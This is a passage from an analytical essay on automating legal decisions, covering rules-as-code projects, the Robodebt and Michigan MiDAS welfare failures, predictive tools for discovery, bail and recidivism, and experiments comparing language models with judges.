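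A fair comparison also has to account for how little time judges have now. Speakers at the conference that Saxena covered described American judges who have more than 100 cases on some mornings. In a three-hour session, that leaves less than two minutes for each case, with or without AI.

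## How far written rules can be run as code

Before an agency can automate even a bound decision, someone has to turn the law into a program. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe how their group at Imperial College London did this for most of the Act, which had just created several new classes of British citizenship.

### From a section of an Act to a program

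The group wrote each provision as a rule with one conclusion and a list of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act deals with people born in the United Kingdom. Slightly simplified, the rule is that a person acquires British citizenship on a given date if:

1. the person was born in the UK;
2. the birth took place on that date;
3. the Act was in force by then; and
4. at least one parent was, on that date, a British citizen or settled in the UK.

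The program works backwards from the conclusion. In the paper's example, the user asks whether a boy called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program finds the rule above and checks each condition in turn. The user states that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983. The Act came into force on 1 January 1983, so the first three conditions hold.

For the fourth condition, the user names Peter's father, William. William was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1), but under another rule people became British citizens if they were citizens of the UK and Colonies with the right of abode in the UK just before the Act came into force. The user confirms that this was true of William, so he was British when Peter was born, which made Peter British too. The program also checks that Peter is alive and has not lost his citizenship, then returns yes.

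The user can type "why" to see the reason for a question, or "how" to see the rules behind the answer, so anyone who disputes the answer can see which step to challenge.

Even in this easy case, the program left its user to decide whether William had the right of abode, a legal question that depended on an earlier statute, the Immigration Act 1971. A student in the group later encoded part of that Act, but statutes refer to other statutes so often that it is hard to know where to stop.

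Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues explain that this was easier than building most expert systems of the time because the law is already written down, whereas programmers usually had to draw out knowledge that experts could not easily put into words.

However, the group repeatedly had to revise its rules when it reached later sections of the Act. It first treated parenthood as a fact with no date. Under the Act, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate when the parents later married, so every rule that mentioned a parent had to include the date from which the person counted as one. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules, and ran about 150 of them on a small computer.

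The work also exposed a gap in the Act. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless somebody shows otherwise. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is British. The Act makes no provision for this case, so its drafters seem not to have considered it. A programmer who finds such a gap must either leave the case to an official or choose an answer that Parliament did not provide.

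The group had chosen an unusually suitable law, since it was fairly self-contained and, in 1983, too new for courts to have interpreted. Sergot and colleagues said they were applying rules mechanically and had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

### "Of good character"

Foreigners who apply to become British must meet a different list of conditions, set out in Schedule 1 to the British Nationality Act 1981. On the main route, they must have spent no more than 450 days outside the UK in the past five years, and no more than 90 in the past year. A program can count the days and find that an applicant who spent 400 days abroad, 60 of them in the past year, meets both limits. The applicant must also be "of good character", which a program can't check by counting.

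Sergot and colleagues handled such open-textured phrases by assuming that the condition was met and stating that assumption in the answer. The program concludes that the applicant qualifies if he is of good character, and a person decides whether he is. They handled official discretion similarly. The minister may overlook too many days abroad in special circumstances, so a programmer can add a second rule that applies only if the minister has decided to overlook them.

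The group also mentioned a more ambitious method, replacing a vague phrase with rules of thumb drawn from past cases. Britain now has such rules. It wrote them for human staff, but a program could perfectly apply the one on prison sentences. According to the Home Office's *Good character requirement* (2026), officials will normally refuse anybody who has received a prison sentence of at least 12 months. Two sentences of nine and six months count as 15 months if served one after the other, but not if served at the same time.

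A program could not easily apply the word "normally". Staff must weigh an applicant's offences, debts and dishonesty against good points such as contributions to society, and the list of factors in the guidance is explicitly incomplete. Someone with three minor offences in six months might count as a persistent offender even though someone with four in ten years might not.

The government can make the "good character" test more mechanical by adding further rules of thumb. In February 2025 it told staff that they should normally refuse applicants who had entered the country illegally. The High Court upheld this policy, according to Gherson's *High Court upholds Home Office’s ‘good character’ policy*. A program could check how an applicant arrived, but somebody would still have to decide which applicants deserve an exception.

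### One benefit, two programs

Many people now call this approach "rules as code". It suits taxes and benefits especially well, because most of their conditions concern ages, dates and sums of money. Once programmers have encoded a benefit correctly, the software can calculate it for a million households with little extra work.

Catala is a programming language designed for turning written law into code. As a trial, its developers encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depend on the number of dependent children in a household. The rules occupy 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. According to *Catala* (2021), the program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law, and it runs an online calculator that anybody can use.

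The developers compared their program with OpenFisca, open-source software for calculating taxes and benefits that also began in France. The two programs gave different results, and the developers traced the difference to OpenFisca's code. French law puts an income cap on family benefits, but an article elsewhere in the legal code lifts the cap for families with one child in the overseas territories.

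Applying that exception didn't require general reasoning, but someone had to notice it, and the comparison was a good way to catch the oversight. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for years because the program gives nearly every user the right answer.

General-purpose models can now draft such code from the text of a statute, which should make the translation much quicker. An agency would still have to check that the draft had not dropped an exception. It could have two teams encode the law separately, then find the cause whenever their programs give different results for the same household. The teams should use different models, so that they don't both repeat one model's misreading.

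### An average that created debts

Programs like these are reliable only if the facts entered into them are correct. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover suspected welfare overpayments. The law based these benefits on a person's actual earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what each employer had paid over a longer period, which could be a whole year.

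The welfare department had compared the two sets of records for years, but only to decide which files to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, obtained exact pay details from the employer. The government wanted Robodebt to deal with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as few staff as possible.

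A letter told each person to explain the mismatch online. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and raised a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty. People who logged on and truthfully confirmed their annual pay could also end up with a debt, because nobody had warned them that the system would average it.

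Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, stops work, and claims a benefit from January to June. She earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, but averaging gives A$1,000 in all 26. To see what this does to her benefit, take an invented one that pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100:

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
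| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |
| False debt | None | A$450 |

She reported her income honestly and owes nothing. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850, and a 10% penalty would raise it to A$6,435.

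Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, was in almost this position. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and claimed a student benefit in the second. Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the Royal Commission and reported, in an article republished by Austaxpolicy, that only a small share of recipients with any income had a stable one over the year, ranging from under 3% to 10% depending on the benefit. Among those whose incomes varied, more than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight.

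### What officials knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of calculating payments would not change.

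The design also made mistakes hard to correct. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so people would reply online. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the system could be expected to average the incomes of many who never replied.

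Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. In June 2026 it approved another, of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the official inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

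The judge in the 2021 case called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. Two years later, the Royal Commission was harsher. After obtaining more than 958,000 documents from the government and hearing 115 witnesses, it found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. It also found that the Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other watchdogs had done nothing effective to stop the scheme.

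Two of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. In the first, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, and said that people should have a clear way to seek review and that departments should publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. In the second, it suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Publication might have exposed Robodebt early, since anyone who knew that benefits depended on fortnightly income could have seen the error in dividing a year's pay by 26.

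### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that searched benefit claims for fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007.

The best-known figure for its error rate, 93%, comes from an early review in which the state rejected 20,965 of the 22,427 computer fraud findings it examined (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The complete review covered 62,784 findings. The state reversed about 70% of them and refunded US$20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). The State of Michigan gives a reversal rate of 44% for the 22,589 cases in which an investigator had played some part, so the rate for the other 40,195 must have been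 about 85%.

These are shares of the fraud findings, not of all benefit claims. A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The state said that in most reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 of the cases in which staff had been involved. The agency had reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures. Because employers were often slow to do so, some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming benefits.

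The agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015. People it had wrongly accused waited until 2024 for a further US$20 million from a settlement (University of Michigan Ford School, 2024).

### Reasoning, legality and human checks

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Figures from Michigan seem to support this, since the state reversed 44% of findings that involved an investigator and about 85% of the rest. This comparison is rough, because the computer may have referred a different kind of case to investigators.

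A human check does little good if the checker applies the same faulty method. Averaging accounts for about a third of staff-assisted cases in Michigan's progress report, so staff had repeatedly let through findings that rested on it. In 2015 Australian officers ran a manual version of Robodebt, which also raised debts from the employer's figure if the person contacted did not respond. A debt based only on an average would have been just as unlawful if an officer had signed it.

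The old Australian reviews worked better because officers not only approved the result but also found out what people had earned in each fortnight. Robodebt's savings came largely from leaving that fact-finding to welfare recipients. Removing the officers' work mattered a great deal, mainly because it removed the source of the facts that the law required.

A lack of general reasoning explains less of Robodebt. The correct calculation is simpler than the one for French family benefits, which Catala handles, and a narrow program with the right data could have done it. The program could also have followed a rule against raising any debt without evidence of income for the fortnight in question. The scheme's designers were capable of general reasoning and had legal advice. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina similarly blames people's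 poor judgement about what the machine could do, not the machine.

General reasoning matters more in Michigan, because fraud depends on what somebody intended. A wage record may conflict with a claim because of a lie, a misread form or an employer's mistake, and telling these apart can require knowing almost anything about the person's circumstances. MiDAS could reasonably have flagged the conflict and let an investigator decide whether to allege fraud. But better reasoning about intent would not have justified the findings that relied on averaged wages, because the agency had no proof that those people had worked in the weeks they claimed for.

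Unlawful design best explains Robodebt's failure, and a flawed method of proof explains much of what went wrong with MiDAS. Both cases show that establishing the facts that benefit rules depend on can be expensive, not that software cannot apply the rules. An agency that wants to automate the whole job must either pay for that work or obtain better records. For example, if employers reported pay for each fortnight, a program could compare it with what the claimant had declared for that fortnight instead of relying on an average.

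## How far systems trained on past decisions can go

Statistical systems that learn from past decisions through proxies, as in Surden's example of electronic discovery, are narrow in the strictest sense because each only sorts or forecasts one kind of thing.

### Finding the relevant documents

In electronic discovery, technology-assisted review divides the search for relevant documents between lawyers and a program:

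1. Lawyers find some likely documents, read them and mark each one as relevant or irrelevant.
2. A classifier, meaning a program that learns to sort items into categories, uses these labels to estimate how likely every other document is to be relevant.
3. Lawyers read the documents with the highest scores and mark them too. The program learns from the new labels and ranks the rest again.
4. When few new relevant documents turn up, the lawyers read a random sample of what is left, to estimate how many they have missed.

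*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version of the method that needs only a short query or a single relevant document from the user to start. The third step then repeats until people have reviewed nearly all the relevant documents.

Recall and precision measure how well a review worked. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it picks out that are relevant. Suppose 200 of a company's 10,000 emails are relevant, and a review picks out 180 emails, of which 150 are relevant. Its recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and its precision is 150 out of 180, or 83%.

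The last step is necessary because in practice nobody knows that there are 200 relevant emails. If the lawyers read 982 of the 9,820 leftover emails and find five relevant ones, they can estimate that the review missed about 50. This again gives a recall of 75%, but with only five finds the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 90%. When relevant documents are rare, lawyers can have to read a lot of leftover documents to prove that a review was thorough.

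Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared this kind of review with traditional review, in which people read everything. They used results from a 2009 exercise run by a US government standards institute, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that answered mock requests from an opposing party. Law students and professional reviewers also marked samples by hand, and a senior lawyer settled any disagreements that the teams appealed.

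| Subject of the request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Prepay" transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Use of an accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Fantasy football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
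| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was very large, while the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. Manual review had low precision partly because relevant documents were rare. A reviewer who wrongly marked one in every hundred irrelevant documents as relevant would add more than 8,000 false finds to a few thousand real ones over the whole collection.

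People still read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each request. A University of Waterloo team handled four of the five requests with software first developed to filter spam, and spent about 30 hours on each. At the team's first-stage pace of 22 seconds a document, reading the whole collection would have taken about 5,100 hours.

Grossman and Cormack chose the two of the eleven teams that seemed most likely to show that assisted review could beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. Their result is therefore good evidence that a well-run assisted review can beat ordinary manual review, but not that any given product on sale will.

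They also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed, and judged that 65% were plain mistakes and only 4% were cases on which informed people could reasonably disagree. In one of the plain mistakes, a reviewer marked an Enron employee's message about shredding until 11am as unrelated to the destruction of documents. So the program gained a good deal just because it doesn't get tired, without needing to understand the emails better than a lawyer could.

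Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2011 that under American procedural rules, a lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry, the effort should be proportionate to what is at stake, and an incomplete answer counts as a failure to answer. Many lawyers at the time thought that reading every document was the safest way to meet this standard. But people are poor judges of their own thoroughness. In a 1985 experiment, searchers who believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents had found 20%.

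Document review suits a narrow system because lawyers decide what matters in the lawsuit, and the program only applies their judgement to more documents. The Waterloo team also read every document before producing it. A program that forecasts court rulings gets much less help from people.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court usually decides whether to affirm or reverse a lower court's ruling. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) describes a program that forecasts these outcomes. The researchers tested it on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, and for each yearly term the program learned only from earlier terms. It used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from different random parts of the data and averages their predictions. The inputs included the legal issue, the court the case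 came from, and how often each justice had voted to reverse.

Katz and colleagues' program correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes. A simpler method, guessing whichever result had been most common over the previous ten terms, got 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes right. At those rates, the program would get about 27 more cases right in every 1,000. The researchers chose the ten-term window with hindsight, which made the simpler method harder to beat.

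The program's performance relative to simple rules dipped under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. Katz and colleagues could not tell whether the Court had changed in some systematic way. Changes in a court's members and habits are a recurring problem for any system that learns from past decisions, because the older records describe the court as it was before. The Supreme Court mostly takes hard cases, though, so the modest results are weak evidence of how well a program could forecast routine disputes in lower courts.

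Even a perfect forecast would not be a ruling, because a ruling has to give reasons why the outcome is right in law, while a forecast can rest on any facts that go along with the outcome. For example, one of the program's inputs was the time since the Court heard oral argument, because quick decisions tend to be unanimous. That timing can help predict a decision, but a judge could not cite an eight-month wait as a reason for ruling against a party. An earlier paper, *Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes*, examined whether an algorithm that knew no law could reproduce a missing justice's vote, using only the other justices' votes and the Court's voting record. The paper took for granted that the algorithm could not hear the case or write an opinion.

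A language model could now write the missing opinion. But if a court picked the winner by forecast and then had a model write reasons to fit, those reasons would not be why the party won, and rebutting them on appeal might not help the loser. The court would also be adding its forecasts to the records the program learns from, so new arguments would have little chance of changing the law.

A forecast is still useful to people who don't have to justify the result. A company deciding whether to settle a claim wants to know its chance of winning, and it can gain from a program that is right slightly more often than its lawyers.

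### Bail as a forecasting problem

Bail depends more heavily on a forecast than most legal decisions do, because a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on past cases to make this forecast. The cases came from New York City, where the law required judges to consider the risk of flight, so "crime" in the main results means failing to return to court.

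They then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk. When the policy jailed as many people as the judges had, crime fell by up to 24.7%. When it allowed as much crime as before, the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9%. For example, suppose judges jail 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 100 of those they release go on to commit a crime. At best, the policy could jail 300 people and cut the crimes to about 75, or jail about 174 and leave the crimes at 100. A court could also choose something in between, but a forecast can't determine how many people it is worth jailing to prevent a crime.

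The records show what happened only to the people judges released. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this as a general obstacle to comparing machines with people, since human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Suppose two defendants have identical files. One arrives in court sober with a supportive family, and the judge releases him. The other threatens a witness in the corridor, and the judge jails him. The released man behaves well. A program that has only the files then learns that people with such files are safe to release, because his is the only outcome on record.

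Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by relying on courts' almost random assignment of cases to judges. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Researchers can have the program pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know what all 90 did after release. If the program's 80 committed fewer crimes, it chose its extra ten better than the strict judge did.

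This comparison cannot show what would happen if a court released someone whom even the most lenient judge would jail. A policy that jails the same number of people but chooses them differently must release some whom the judges jailed, so the headline figures depend partly on assumptions about those people, and the words "up to" in the results matter.

A program can also look better than a judge because the judge had a different aim. A judge may care more about preventing one stabbing than three missed hearings, or may worry about jailing too many people of one race. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in the simulation, including violent crime, and that the program could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. These findings answer the objection for the aims the researchers tested, but not for others, such as keeping a defendant's children out of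 care.

The simulation also has the program make the decisions instead of the judge. A court is more likely to show the judge the program's score, and the benefit then depends on when the judge follows it. A judge who overrules the program in the wrong cases could eliminate most of the benefit.

### The wrong target in the wrong place

Other researchers doubt that agencies should make decisions this way at all. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict people's futures and acting on those predictions. The definition excludes a rules engine that calculates benefits and a program that learns to grade essays by copying human graders, because neither predicts the future. The team gathered 47 examples from 387 documents and examined eight closely, including a bail tool and a system for choosing which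 families to investigate for child abuse.

Wang and colleagues first object that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Kleinberg and other economists had compared some policy choices to taking an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain because carrying one has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found any real policy problem like this. For example, setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A defendant who is likely to miss a hearing because she has no childcare might need a babysitter more than detention, but a judge cannot tell from a risk score which would work.

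Developers must also choose something measurable to predict, and it may not be what matters. An American health company sold hospitals a tool to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. According to Wang and colleagues, the tool predicted what patients would cost, which is a poor guide to need when some people have trouble getting care. Criminal justice tools have the same problem because they usually predict arrests, which leave out burglars the police never catch and include innocent people.

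Tools are also used in places where conditions differ from those in their training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pre-trial decisions, was based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. A score that indicated real danger in the original data therefore indicated a much lower risk there, and courts that relied on it would detain too many people.

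Wang and colleagues list four more flaws. Two of these are that people change their behaviour to improve their scores and that a proper appeals process uses up the savings. They find at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems and conclude that developers should have to justify a tool before an agency adopts it.

Several of these objections also apply to judges, who have vague targets, never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released, and may carry habits from one court to another. A defender of the bail program can say that it only has to do better than the judges. Wang and colleagues point out a third option, a short formula that an official can work out by hand, which often predicts about as well as machine learning. People can read such a formula, argue about it and check their own score.

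### Two kinds of fairness

The best-known dispute over such a tool concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded from records in Broward County, Florida, that COMPAS was biased against black people. ProPublica calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a score predicting a future crime of any kind. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly marked a larger share of black defendants as risky.

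In its *Response to ProPublica*, the tool's maker, Northpointe, analyzed the same data and rejected ProPublica's conclusion. It argued that a high score meant much the same thing for both races, because similar shares of high-scoring black and white defendants reoffended.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool flags high-risk people in two groups of 1,000, and people in Group A reoffend more often:

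| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

By Northpointe's measure, which is precision, the tool treats the groups equally. By ProPublica's measure, the false positive rate in the last row, a harmless member of Group A is four times as likely to get a bad score. If *b* is the share of a group that reoffends, *p* is precision and *r* is recall, then:

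false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *r*

If *p* and *r* are the same for both groups but *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ unless the tool produces no false positives. The developers could bring Group A's rate down to 10% while keeping precision at 60%, but the tool would then flag only 15% of Group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of Group B's. A better algorithm can't remove this conflict unless its predictions are nearly perfect, and the same arithmetic applies to judges who sort defendants by instinct.

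Somebody therefore has to decide which measure matters more. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everybody, while a defendant who would never reoffend cares mostly about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Choosing between them is a value judgement that statistics cannot settle and lawmakers have not made. Using arrests to measure reoffending makes the problem worse. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, *b* will be too high for that group, and a tool with equal measured precision will overstate the danger from black defendants.

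Critics also questioned whether COMPAS was worth using. The article *Psychological AI* notes that courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants and that, although it uses over 130 undisclosed variables, it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

That finding came from an experiment by Dressel and Farid, and defenders of risk tools have a good reply. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant. Judges have a lot of information about each defendant and seldom get immediate feedback, so these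 conditions are closer to a real court than those of the original experiment.

### What happened when agencies used the tools

A system that does well on past records may do worse in use. The clearest measurement Wang and colleagues cite comes from medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed that it would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not between 76% and 83% of the time. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, a 2021 study found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

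Public agencies have had worse failures. In 2013 the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, many based on incorrect data, and left some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros and no way to contest them. The prime minister and the cabinet eventually resigned. Oregon withdrew a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate after critics said a similar one in Pennsylvania was racially biased.

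These examples come from critics who were looking for failures, so they don't show how often such tools fail. They do suggest that before an agency relies on one, it should check whether the forecasts are accurate on its own recent cases and whether people can correct the data about themselves.

Newer models may forecast better. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* reported in 2025 that two models of reoffending in the UK outperformed existing instruments. The researchers adjusted the best ones to meet at least one definition of fairness, and think the models are good enough for police to consider using. But nearly half of offenders in the UK commit another crime within a year of release, so even an accurate forecast would flag many people, and the police would still have to decide what to do about each of them.

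## Whether applying the rules correctly amounts to judging

A general-purpose model can read a case file, decide the case and write reasons, which neither a rules engine nor a risk score can do. Legal scholars have given models case files that judges had decided in earlier experiments, then compared the decisions. The models followed the law more closely than the judges did, and scholars disagree about whether that makes the models better at judging.

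### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They made four versions of the file, varying whether the trial court's decision agreed or conflicted with an earlier precedent and whether legally irrelevant details made the defendant seem sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw one version, with briefs on a single disputed point of law that was easy to understand.

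The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the trial court's decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned what the defendant was like.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, the reverse of the result for the judges. Law students had also taken part in the experiment, and GPT-4o decided much as they did.

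The 31 judges were spread over four versions, about eight per version, and the 45-point gap between the two defendants amounts to about seven judges. That is enough to suggest that the defendant mattered, but a moderate effect of precedent could easily have gone unnoticed in such a small group. Spamann and Klöhn had also chosen a weak precedent, which a judge might reasonably have given little weight. Every version was of the same appeal, so the experiment shows how GPT-4o responded to two features of one case, not how well it would decide appeals in general.

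### A car crash and two states' laws

For *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran turned to an experiment with a clearer legal answer. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented car accident case. The judges had to work out whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which affected the award because only one state's law capped damages.

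Klerman and Spamann varied where the court sat, where the accident happened, where the parties lived and which side was more sympathetic. Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which had to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. If both parties live in one state and crash in the other, that can be the state where they live.

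GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the judges did so in 52%. Gemini 3 Pro also followed it in every case, but some other models did not. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the judges occasionally got facts or law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

A score of 52% on a question with two answers could come from guessing, but either of two consistent habits would produce nearly the same score. If every judge picked the law that gave the victim full compensation, they would be right in the roughly half of cases where the cap did not apply. If every judge applied the law of the place of the accident, they would always be right in Wyoming and always wrong in South Dakota.

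Judges show signs of both habits. Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported in an earlier draft that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, they add that judges who were supposed to use the looser standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway. These departures from the law were therefore probably not random.

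Not all of the judges' departures from the law were clearly errors. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure as an error, but acknowledges that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. A departure in the South Dakota version is therefore weaker evidence that a judge erred than one in the Wyoming version.

The Wyoming version is also weak evidence about general reasoning, because a rules engine could give the answer once somebody has entered the place of the accident. The South Dakota version is a better test because GPT-5 had to weigh the two states' connections to the dispute, though the researchers still had one correct answer in mind. In their own courts, the judges could have asked a clerk to check a technical point like this.

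### Law or justice, as instructed

Both experiments tested whether models follow the law, but neither was designed to make the law conflict with a fair result. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, created that conflict in six experiments using vignettes (short case descriptions). They compared about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

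Suppose a lease lets a tenant stay for another year if she returns a form by 1 March, and she returns it on 2 March because she was in hospital. A person deciding the case might forgive a delay of one day but not two months, weighing the deadline against the reason for missing it. Katz and Zamir found that the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in their reasoning, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference to the models, though it did to people.

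Posner and Saran had also tried to make GPT-4o less rigid. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it explicitly to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Katz and Zamir tried similar prompts on their three models with slightly more success, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

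The summary suggests that this formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. Katz and Zamir's results count against that, since a different instruction was enough to make models disregard the rules altogether. The models lacked a setting between following the rules and disregarding them. So whoever writes the instruction chooses between law and justice for every case at once, while a judge can choose case by case.

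Other instructions have less predictable effects. Vanderbilt Law School describes a study of how readily models favour breaking a contract. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney increased Claude Opus 4.1's tendency to favour a breach by 24.4 percentage points, reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points and had no effect on GPT-5's. A court that switched to another company's model but kept the same instructions could therefore change its decisions without meaning to.

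Stronger models may be better at balancing than the 2024 and 2025 models Katz and Zamir used. But Posner and Saran's two experiments suggest that newer models follow clear law even more strictly, so greater ability alone may not make models more flexible.

### If the departures are mistakes

One reading of these results is that the judges got it wrong. The law is supposed to treat like cases alike, and a man who loses his appeal because he is unlikable has good reason to complain. The judges' written reasons support this reading because they never mention the defendant's character. If the judges thought it should count, they could have said so and let a higher court disagree. They may not have noticed its influence, or may have known they could not defend it.

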